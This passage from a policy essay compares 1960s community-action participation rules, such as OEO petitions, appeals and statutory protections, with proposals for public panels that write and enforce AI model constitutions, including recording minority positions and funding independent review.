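The strongest evidence is for giving communities a legal right to resist the withdrawal of their role. In 1973 a court stopped the closure of the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) because a statute protected it and community agencies could sue. ICANN's voters had no comparable legal right when the board ended their elections.

Current federal law, *42 USC 9908*, gives each agency some protection against its state. A state may not end an agency's block grant funding, or cut it below the agency's previous share, without notice, a hearing on the record and good cause. The federal government can review the decision. The law protects an agency's share of the state's grant, but not the size of that grant. If an agency received 5 percent of a $10 million grant, or $500,000, and Congress cut the grant to $6 million, the agency could get $300,000 without a hearing.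 The law also did not stop the federal government from delaying payments in 2026.

People can sue over even a loosely worded right. In *Bouchard v. Washington* (1972), plaintiffs sued the city and the federal housing department in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arguing that the defendants had violated their rights to "widespread citizen participation" and "local initiative" under the Model Cities Act. But vague wording gives a judge more room to side with officials, so a right to a particular vote or hearing would be easier to enforce.

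A developer could create similar protection by putting several years of the panel's budget in a trust with independent trustees. It could also sign a contract that lets the panel sue if the developer ignores a decision. The contract would need a deadline, such as a promise to apply each new rule to every model released more than six months after the panel adopts the rule.

The same protection could keep a corrupt or incompetent panel in place, so the contract should have an end date and let an outside arbitrator remove the panel for stated reasons. A statute would bind developers that did not volunteer, but a legislature can repeal it, as Congress did with the Community Action Program's statute in 1981.

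### Written reasons and appeal

OEO's instruction gave the losing side several ways to record its objections in writing. Neighborhood councils and program committees that took part in planning attached their written approval or dissent to the agency's plans before the plans went to OEO. Representatives of the poor wrote their own section of the agency's yearly self-evaluation. OEO also said it would not approve an application that lacked a plan to improve participation.

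Groups could use the petition procedure to complain that they had no influence over programs or that the agency had refused to fund one they proposed. The board had to notify OEO within five days of receiving the complaint, discuss it in public, and send OEO its decision and reasons. But petitioners were appealing to the same board that had refused them. OEO could use the board's report when it next considered the agency's grant, but the instruction did not commit OEO to reversing the decision.

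The Mississippi preschool dispute shows the use and limits of written reasons. OEO's criticism of the group's accounts gave supporters something specific to answer, but an OEO staff member was already looking for a replacement for the group. A written reason can be true without being the main reason. An appeal needs someone who can examine the evidence and reverse the decision, as the OEO director could when a governor vetoed a grant.

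If a developer changed a panel's decision about an AI constitution, it could be required to publish the change, its reasons and its test results within two weeks. A reviewer whom the developer could not dismiss would then uphold or reverse the change. The reviewer could read in private any reasons that might reveal how to misuse the model.

The rule that applies during the appeal may matter more than the reasons. If the developer's version stays in force while the reviewer takes a year to decide, the developer has in effect vetoed the panel's rule for that year. The panel's rule should apply in the meantime unless the reviewer finds an urgent danger, though some bad rules would then harm people before the reviewer decided.

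### Keeping losing views on record

Some disagreements will remain after a fair appeal. Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution mark each provision in one of three ways:

- A settled provision has no serious objection left after discussion.
- A contested provision has a main text and one or more minority texts, each with a note of who supported it and why.
- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until the model is in use, for example because the laws of two countries conflict.

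A provision can be labeled contested only if the disagreement over it persists after an informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The person who asks for the label has to show that the provision meets these conditions.

In the housing chatbot example, tenants want the chatbot to explain how to withhold rent lawfully, while small landlords want it to recommend mediation first. If both groups still hold these views after hearing the evidence, the panel could adopt the tenants' text and record the landlords' version beside it. A dispute over whether withholding rent leads to more evictions would not qualify for this treatment, because research could settle it.

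Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to draft the majority and minority texts, since a separate group might write the minority's case badly. The panel would review contested provisions on a schedule and could later promote a minority text or drop the "contested" label. Beltoft and colleagues compare this to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. A record of the minority texts would also help auditors detect capture, because they could see whether the same group lost in every revision.

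A reader of the public constitution from Anthropic's 2023 experiment could not tell that participants had disagreed about the common good and individual liberty, because it included no record of their disagreement. OEO's 1968 forms recorded disagreement more fully.

After a panel records a disagreement, someone must still decide how the model should behave. The model could describe both positions, follow the main text unless a particular community chose the other position, or hand the question to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to those who train and deploy the model, which could return some of the panel's power to the developer. When a panel labels a disagreement, it should therefore also choose the model's behavior.

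Too many labels could also make a constitution unclear, and bad actors could exploit the procedure. In the researchers' simulation, the committee recognized 83 percent of genuine disagreements on average when bad actors tried to capture it, but only 46 percent when they flooded it with false claims. There is no evidence yet from a real panel and a trained model.

### Three proposals for reviving participation

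*Democratizing AI in public administration* (Taylor, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviving "maximum feasible participation" for AI systems that public agencies use, in the hope of reducing inequality and building trust among people whom such systems often treat badly. A welfare office is a promising place to try this because, unlike a company with a global chatbot, it knows whom it serves and already answers to elected officials. However, the phrase itself is the weakest part of the 1964 Act to revive. An agency that adopted it would need to specify the scope of participation, the allocation of seats and the process for appeals, all of which Congress left out.

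Gilman's brief, which draws on antipoverty and environmental programs, calls for public participation from the decision to adopt a system through its monitoring. It also recommends outreach, training, a dedicated budget, clear limits on what the public can change, and measures of success that the public helps choose. Most important for comparison with CAP, it recommends laws that require participation and let people enforce that requirement, because companies can withdraw voluntary programs.

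Gilman's main model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the likely effects of major projects and involve the public before going ahead. Gilman cites studies in which these requirements produced better environmental results or led agencies to drop unpopular projects. But the law only requires agencies to consider objections. An AI law that copied it would give people an enforceable right to be consulted and could still leave the final decision with the developer.

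In one of Gilman's examples, tenants won without a seat on a board. In 2019 their landlord in Brooklyn planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. The tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Their campaign resembles the mobilization model of community action more than the three-part board. It suggests that money for independent organizers and lawyers may sometimes do more for tenants than a third of the votes on a panel.

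Some legal scholars argue that participation failed partly because it came too early. They say that regulators in the 1960s relied on fixed rules and central enforcement, while many activists relied on confrontation. Under the newer approach of New Governance, local groups try solutions, measure the results and revise their rules, while national institutions coordinate the work. These scholars also think social movements are now more willing to monitor performance and negotiate over policy. On this view, the idea behind community action was sound, and conditions for it are better now.

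The measurement would correct one of OEO's failures, and it suits AI because researchers can ask every new version of a model the same questions. The claim about flexibility is less convincing. CAP was already local and experimental, and OEO could rewrite its handbooks. It used that freedom to expand participation in 1965 and to stop enforcing it strictly soon afterward. *Mobilization and Poverty Law* points out that governance theorists now repeat the old promise that participation will improve policy and bring new voices into democracy. Other critics of New Governance say its loose structures can make officials less accountable to poor people.

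The New Governance approach would best suit communities that adapt their own copies of an open-weight model, because they could try different rules and compare the results. Gilman's legal mandates would do more for people affected by a shared model, who cannot choose another version of its hard rules. A mandate could fix the panel's powers, funding and right of appeal while letting it revise the rules after each round of tests.
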